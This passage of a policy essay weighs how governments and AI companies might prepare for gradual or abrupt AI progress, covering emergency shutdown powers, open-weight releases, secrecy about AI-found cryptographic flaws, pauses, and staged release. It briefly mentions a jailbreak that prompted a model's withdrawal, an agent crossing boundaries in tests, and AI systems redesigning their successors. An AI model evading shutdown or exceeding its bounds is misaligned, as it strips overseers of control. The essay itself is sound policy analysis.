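For such threats, the company has to be the first to stop the system. It could give engineers on duty standing authority to halt a run, without asking an executive, when an agent crosses a defined boundary, and software could do it automatically. The government's power is a backup for when the company refuses, is too slow, or wants to restart before it understands the problem. That role is smaller than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, but still valuable. In July, OpenAI's security team closed the holes it knew about and let the tests resume. An outsider with the power to forbid the restart might have prevented the break-in.

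Officials have more time to issue an emergency order when a danger develops slowly. If they learned that a company's AI systems had begun to redesign their own successors, with each round taking weeks, they could complete even a three-day procedure between rounds. But they would have difficulty finding evidence to support the order, because the company might not have had an incident. Neither American bill clearly covers a model that is improving very fast but behaving perfectly.

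### Copied and open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because every copy ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or weights that a thief has copied.

Suppose there are n copies in different places, and authorities find and stop each one with probability q. If their chances are independent, the probability of stopping them all is

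q^n.

If officials have an independent 98% chance of stopping each copy of a model, their chance of stopping every copy is about 36% for 50 copies and less than 2% for 200. For most purposes they don't need to stop every copy, because a model on one slow machine can do less harm than a model on thousands of fast ones. But if a single copy is enough to help someone make a pathogen, stopping nearly all of them isn't enough.

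This problem occurred on a small scale in the June case. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was one of the models that could reproduce the attack in Amazon's report. The order took a heavily guarded American model off the market, while Kimi K2.7, which Washington could not recall, remained available for the same task.

Powers over data centres cover more AI systems than powers over developers. The British amendment would let a minister shut down any AI system used or deployed by a data centre that serves many people in Britain or runs essential services, whoever had trained it. That would include an open-weight model on rented chips, but not one on a private computer or in another country. For those models, governments have to rely on resilience, such as repaired software and working backups, and on decisions made before anyone releases the weights.

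Even a successful shutdown can weaken cyber defence. Mythos 5's users were trusted partners looking for flaws in important software, and the June order stopped their work for two weeks. If a rival or a criminal group had obtained a similar model during that time, the defenders would have lacked their best tool. An order aimed only at the public release would have let the partners keep working.

### What misuse costs if growth is gradual

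If AI capabilities grow slowly enough for normal lawmaking, a government will seldom need an emergency power, and most of the power's effects will come from mistakes and abuse. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list of preparations because they feared abuse. Two months later, the government committed the kind of abuse they feared without any new law.

Some of the damage is easy to see. Customers lost access to a product for more than two weeks. Four days after the order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, cited it as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers in American companies to return to China.

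The most serious effect may be that companies keep quiet. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a kind of weapon. Other companies could easily conclude that they should say less about what their models can do. Amazon's staff joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and the next company to find a jailbreak might hesitate to tell the White House. An emergency power depends on early warnings, so if its misuse discourages companies from giving them, the government will also be less ready for abrupt growth.

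### The case for having the power in advance

Supporters of a statute reply that the government will act in an emergency whether or not it has a suitable law. In June, officials wanted a model offline and used export controls, so they had to write an order about foreigners when their concern was hacking. A suitable law could at least have let them address hacking directly. This is a strong reply to Winter and Bullock, because leaving a power off the list doesn't prevent governments from improvising one.

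Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Trump administration's stumbles on AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed, but that companies could at least have predicted what they required.

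Legislating early also gives companies time to build a way to shut down their models. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Engineers have to build that ability into systems that may run across many data centres, and then test it. If capabilities grew abruptly, there would be no time to do this, and a shutdown order would be useless unless the switch already existed.

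A new statute will stop governments from improvising with other laws only if it limits their use. The Lieu-Moran bill would leave export controls and supply-chain designations as they are, so a government that disliked the bill's procedures could use those instead. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Even this might leave a gap, because the June order did not formally suspend anything. It required a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic carried out the shutdown itself. A better clause would cover any order whose practical effect is to take a model offline.

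### Which safeguards lower the regret?

A safeguard is most valuable if it prevents abuse under gradual growth without slowing the response under abrupt growth. Time limits do this well. Suppose a danger is real with probability p, a shutdown would prevent it with probability s, the harm would cost H, and each day offline costs C. An order lasting d days is worth its cost if

p > (C × d) / (s × H).

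With invented figures of $50 million a day for C, $10 billion for H and 50% for s, a three-day order makes sense if the danger is more than 3% likely to be real. For an order as long as the one in June, the threshold is 18%, and a six-month order would never be worth it. Officials could therefore act quickly on weak evidence if the order expired after three days, but would need better evidence for each extension. The calculation assumes that the company or the government can find out what is wrong in those three days, which is another reason to have experts on call.

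Requiring a judge's approval beforehand, as Anthropic's draft would, protects well against a vindictive official but might take too long against a spreading AI agent. The law could instead let the official act first and require a judge to confirm the order within three days. The judge would need security clearance and a technical adviser, and the government would have to choose the judge and the adviser before any emergency.

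Officials should also have to state in writing what the model can do that other available models can't. This requirement would have helped a great deal in June, because the Commerce Department would have had to explain why Fable had to be withdrawn while models with the same abilities stayed available. Anthropic had checked Amazon's findings against other public models by the evening of the order, so the comparison can be done in hours. Officials could easily meet the requirement if a model posed a truly new danger.

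Officials and companies could also agree on a severity scale in advance. Since June, Anthropic has been drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The ratings are difficult to combine. Suppose Amazon's jailbreak scored 1 out of 5 on the first two and 5 out of 5 on the others, because it added little but anyone could use it. The average is 3, which sounds fairly serious, but multiplying the scores gives 25 out of a possible 625, which sounds trivial. Multiplying is better here, since a jailbreak that adds nothing is harmless however easy it is to use, but the companies and the government need to settle this before they disagree about a real case.

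Restricting a model in steps reduces the damage from a mistaken order. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, regulators would have to consider slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version before shutting it off. When Fable went offline, the disruption was manageable because customers could still use Opus 4.8. Such disruptions will be harder to manage as hospitals and power companies come to rely on particular models. Anyone who runs an essential service on AI should therefore have a tested substitute, which would be just as useful in an ordinary outage.

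Very high thresholds are a poorer safeguard. Requiring a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would prevent most abuse, but if capabilities grow abruptly, the first clear evidence of such a risk may come too late. A lower threshold for a short, limited order and a higher one for a long shutdown would give similar protection against abuse, with less risk of acting too late.

Regular drills would show whether these emergency powers work. The British amendment would require data centres to have secure channels for receiving orders and to rehearse carrying them out. A regulator could send a practice order at an inconvenient hour and record how long the company took to find the right person, isolate a test model and prove that it had stopped. If this took two days, the regulator and the company would know before a real emergency.

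## Where the two kinds of growth call for opposite preparations

Incident reports, trained inspectors and tested shutdown procedures are useful whichever way capabilities grow. But some policies prepare a country for one kind of growth and leave it less ready for the other. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. A government that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want a few powerful models under central control, while one that worries about people using ordinary AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation will want to spread both the technology and the power over it.

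Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can resolve the conflict between the two kinds of preparation. They are right about steps that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a model's weights. But a government can make many decisions in stages, so that it doesn't have to rely entirely on one forecast.

### Open-weight models and restricted access

Wide access helps defenders learn what new models can do. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies running them can watch for abuse and block it. Restricting those models would therefore mostly take them away from defenders. If capabilities grow gradually, each model finds somewhat more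 flaws than the last, and defenders who use it can keep up.

This argument is weaker for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor users. Saxe acknowledges that attackers can remove the safeguards and train the models further for hacking, but still wants American companies to release more of them, because abandoning that market carries risks too. Someone who expects abrupt growth will worry that a single release could give every attacker an ability nobody has prepared for. Defenders are already short of time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

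How much time a restriction can gain depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and counted back to the first day a public closed model had matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which favours openness, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag for hacking in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

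Companies that build closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer. The same lag in months also covers a larger gap in capabilities when progress is faster. Mozilla puts the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so after 4.4 months they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 21 times as long. A restriction would then hold back a much larger advance, but hospitals would still have only 4.4 months to prepare for it.

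A national ban gains less time than these figures suggest. An American ban on open-weight models would have stopped Ergo, but people could still have downloaded Kimi, which is about three months more advanced. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Given the evidence about hacking and general ability, that was the right decision unless China would have agreed to something similar.

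Securing the weights of closed models is much easier to justify. A theft would eliminate the lag for the thief while giving defenders no access, so even people who favour open release have good reason to oppose it. The main drawback is that tight security slows down a company's own researchers.

One of CFG's twenty options, research on making models harder to misuse, could partly reconcile the two approaches by reducing the pressure for restrictive rules on open models. It would remove much of the conflict if the safeguards survived further training by an attacker, but Saxe's point about stripping them out suggests that they don't yet.

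### Publication and secrecy

Publishing a weakness lets other experts check and repair it, but it also helps attackers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the flaws. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

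In July, Anthropic had published a similar discovery. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication could warn engineers away from a weak design at little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at finding such flaws at an ideal time, because the world is choosing new standards.

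The December secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the companies' reassurances. Some attacks are easy to verify, Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only speeds up an impractical calculation is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Partial secrecy also leads to rumours. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

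*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. A slowdown would then mostly delay the people who report what they find.

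The US government once put export controls on encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history is a good reason not to let temporary secrecy become permanent control over a field, but it does little to justify publishing a working attack on a system that banks still use.

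The pace of AI progress affects how long a secret lasts. Suppose hostile researchers have a 3% chance each month of finding the same weakness. The secret then has an 81% chance of lasting through a seven-month move to new standards. At 10% a month, that chance falls to 48%, and at 30%, to 8%. Abrupt growth would raise the monthly chance of discovery, because many more people would soon have a model as good as the one that found the weakness. Withholding the method is still sensible, but a government that expects abrupt growth should put most of its effort into speeding up the repairs, which will probably take hospitals and small banks far longer than AI companies.

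### Waiting for evidence and committing early

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, in the same category. The true risk may be zero, and research could help establish whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more study is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. If they are right, waiting is valuable because it could keep governments from restricting people over a danger that doesn't exist.

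But the astronomers had seven years, knew the date of the possible impact, and could study the asteroid without making it more dangerous. Nobody knows when an AI model might develop a dangerous ability, and the clearest evidence of one may come from a model that already has it.

Committing to a rule early can also go wrong, because it fixes categories that may not fit the technology later. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of treating all of insurance as "high-risk", which would cover both software that makes important decisions about customers and software that only reads scanned forms.

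A government can afford to wait if

time to get the evidence + response time < time until serious harm.

Suppose a government needs 12 months to study a risk and another 12 to respond. If the harm is three years away, it can safely finish the study before starting its response. If the harm is 18 months away, the same approach makes the response six months late. But if the government began the slow parts of its response during the study, such as hiring and drafting, it might need only three more months afterwards and be ready by month 15. It would commit money early but wait for the evidence before deciding whether to restrict anyone. If the harm were six months away, this plan would also fail, and only an early restriction could help.

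### Many authorities or one

Narayanan and Kapoor favour having several regulators, ideally in competition, and leaving as much control as possible with the people and organisations that use AI. One authority's mistake then does less damage, and no single office is worth capturing. They also argue that central control can encourage the systems it should prevent. For example, a developer that wants its model to judge whether a user is malicious may give the model access to the user's search history, which leaves it with more data and more authority.

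The main argument for a single authority is speed. Several agencies that have to agree can take weeks to reach a decision, and if capabilities grow abruptly, a company could go through a generation of models in that time. Separate regulators might also compete for companies by demanding less.

A government can separate the power to notice a danger from the power to act on it. Suppose five offices watch AI companies independently, each with a 60% chance of noticing a danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that at least one notices the danger is 99%, but if all five have to notice it before anyone can act, the chance that anyone can act is only 8%. If any one office can halt a company, the chance of a mistaken halt is 23%, compared with 5% for a single office.

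A better arrangement would let any of the five demand an immediate review and give one official the power to order a short halt, which a court could quickly overturn. This would work at most speeds of growth, though the court's review would help less if growth is so fast that a halt of a few days determines which company leads the world.

### When the choice flips

The same calculation applies to all these conflicts. Suppose a restriction wastes A if growth turns out to be gradual, and the lack of it costs B if growth turns out to be abrupt. Let p be the probability of abrupt growth. Restricting has an expected regret of (1 − p) × A, and not restricting has an expected regret of p × B. Restriction is the better choice when

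p × B > (1 − p) × A,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B).

If A is 1 and B is 9, a government should restrict when the chance of abrupt growth is above 10%.

| A | B | Restrict if the chance of abrupt growth is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

Two people who both put the chance at 5% will therefore disagree about restriction if one thinks B is 9 and the other thinks it is 99. Two people who put it at 15% and 60% will both restrict if they agree that B is 9. The rule can also be written with odds:

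p / (1 − p) × B / A > 1.

In this form, multiplying B by ten has the same effect as multiplying the odds of abrupt growth by ten, which would raise a 10% chance to about 53%. People debating AI policy spend much more time forecasting speed than assessing how bad a surprise would be, though the second question can matter just as much.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Lambert, by contrast, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model Lambert considered about as capable, had been available to download for over a month and little had visibly changed. After a wave of serious software flaws that some called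 "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any.

GLM-5.3 was an imperfect test of Lambert's view. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, below Mythos Preview's 165, though they caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. It came out months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had had time to repair flaws. The episode is fair evidence that releasing such a model after a delay is manageable, but much weaker evidence about what a release in April would have done, or about B for much stronger models.

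The formula assumes that a restriction prevents the whole loss. If an American ban prevents only a third of the loss because Chinese models remain available, B is effectively 3 instead of 9 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The formula also omits any harm a restriction does under abrupt growth, such as depriving defenders of good tools, and any good it does under gradual growth, such as preventing ordinary crime.

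Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They distrust any estimate of p and say that even the direction of some effects is uncertain. They also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a principle that is hard to express as part of A. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban. But leaving a danger alone also exposes people to a risk they never accepted, so the principle doesn't clearly favour doing nothing. The formula still helps two people find out what they disagree about, even if neither trusts the final percentage.

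### Policy can change the kind of growth

The formula also treats p as fixed, but some policies would change it. A pause in AI development is the most disputed example. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, and when it ends, companies can suddenly train much larger models. People call this accumulated room for growth an overhang. Ideas for better training methods could also accumulate if researchers kept publishing them.

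The study found no clear case of an overhang in other technologies. According to a follow-up in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, land speed records came closest, but the effect was partial and didn't last. One reply on the AI Impacts blog gives a good reason why AI may differ. Most technologies stop improving when people stop working on them, whereas the main constraint on AI may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not AI companies pause.

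Estimates of the size of an overhang vary widely. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* suggests that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing, because there would be three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. But Nvidia has released a new generation of the graphics cards in this example about every two years, so three generations would take closer to six years. With only one new generation in three years, a billion dollars would buy about four times as much.

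AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that pauses and restarts would only resume its old rate of growth or would catch up to where it would have been without the pause. Suppose capability doubles every four months and a pause lasts a year.

| Months from now | No pause | Pause, then the old rate | Pause, then full catch-up by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 23 | 2.8 | 8 |
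| 24 | 64 | 8 | 64 |

In the last column, capability doubles every two months once the pause ends. Without a pause, a rule that works only until capability has grown fourfold would have eight months to take effect. With the pause, it would have 16 months, 12 during the pause and four after it. The pause therefore helps with preparation that people can do without seeing the next models, such as repairing hospital software, building inspection equipment or passing a law. It hurts preparation that depends on studying those models, because researchers would have less time with each one.

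*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the overhang from a pause does the most harm if companies can use it up much faster than AI would have passed through the same stages without the pause. If building the data centres and training the models takes as long as those stages would have taken anyway, the pause does little harm. Plan A tries to limit the problem by controlling chips as well as training, whereas a ban on large training runs alone would leave chips uncontrolled.

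Some people once drew the opposite conclusion from the overhang argument. They wanted AI to advance as quickly as possible, so that the most capable systems would always need most of the world's computers and a breakthrough could not suddenly fill idle machines with more of them. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls this "a pretty bad argument" and says racing ahead would be suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make such AI safe. Racing also gives up time that a government could certainly use, and the jump it is meant to prevent may not happen anyway.

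Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the general case for treating the speed of AI progress as something people can influence. Writing for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, they define takeoff much as Bostrom does and prefer a slow one for three reasons. Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would spread, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work. And several groups would probably develop advanced AI, which would preserve more of the existing balance of power, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure this is good overall.

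Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw two conclusions that seem to conflict. Technical safety researchers should mostly assume a fast takeoff, because little other work would get done in that case, so each extra contribution would count for more. People choosing a strategy should not assume one, because their choices may affect how likely it is. If everyone plans as though a race is certain, they may start one. They also worried that even drawing attention to recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build it. That warning comes too late, since the leading companies already use AI in their own research, but the argument still applies to how fast governments let such research proceed.

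Someone replied that the argument might depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If safety is almost hopeless in a fast takeoff, extra work on that case achieves little, however neglected it is. The answer was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has a robust argument about how hard the problem is. That is reasonable for a research community, which can spread its work over both cases. A government also has to consider that it may have little influence over the speed of takeoff if other countries keep developing AI.

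A policy's effect on p, the probability of abrupt growth, can outweigh its direct effects. Suppose doing nothing leads to a loss of 9 if growth is abrupt and none if it is gradual, while a pause leads to a loss of 3 if growth is abrupt and 1 if it is gradual. With a 20% chance of abrupt growth, the expected loss is 1.8 for doing nothing and 1.4 for the pause. If chips piled up during the pause and raised that chance above 40%, the pause's expected loss would exceed the 1.8 from doing nothing. If the pause lowered the chance to 10%, its expected loss would fall to 1.2. A proposal for a pause should therefore specify what happens to chips and research while it lasts, and how companies would be allowed to restart.

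### Ways to hedge

A partial restriction can be better than both extremes. In the earlier case, a permanent ban on open-weight release wastes 1 under gradual growth, and having no restriction loses 9 under abrupt growth. A six-month delay might waste only 0.1 and prevent a third of the loss. The delay is the best of the three options if the chance of abrupt growth is between about 3% and 13%. Free release is better below that range, and the ban is better above it. So compromise can work, despite Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, if the first few months of caution waste little and prevent a good share of the loss.

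Staged release applies this to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a head start and lets the company widen or narrow access as it learns. The head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up, three to seven months by the estimates above. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A small hospital is unlikely to be a trusted tester, so staged release protects it only if a tester repairs the software it uses.

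Delayed openness does the same for weights. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights after repairing the most serious flaws it can find. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered version, in which a developer may share more as it demonstrates safety but must hold back where there is a credible threat of misuse. A test based on evidence is better than a fixed delay if growth speeds up, because six months may be too short for a model that is far ahead of its predecessors. But the test needs a competent judge, and without a deadline for the decision, a developer could wait indefinitely.

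An expiry date limits the waste if a restriction turns out to be unnecessary. It suits secrecy particularly well. Anthropic and OpenAI could commit to publishing their cryptographic methods once the most important systems have moved to the new standards, or by a fixed date unless an independent reviewer objects. With laws, gridlock in Congress could let a restriction lapse in the middle of a crisis if it needs renewal, or make it permanent if it needs repeal. An agency could instead renew the restriction for short periods based on published evidence, up to a limit that only Congress can extend.

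It helps to take reversible steps first, but some steps are harder to reverse than they look. A company can withdraw access to a closed model, but it cannot recall published weights or a published attack, which favours caution about release. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. An agency may not give up a power once it has the staff and budget to exercise it, and a company that has stopped releasing open models may lose the people who knew how to do it. Governments should therefore decide how a restriction will end before they impose it, and practise lifting it on a model that has turned out to be harmless.
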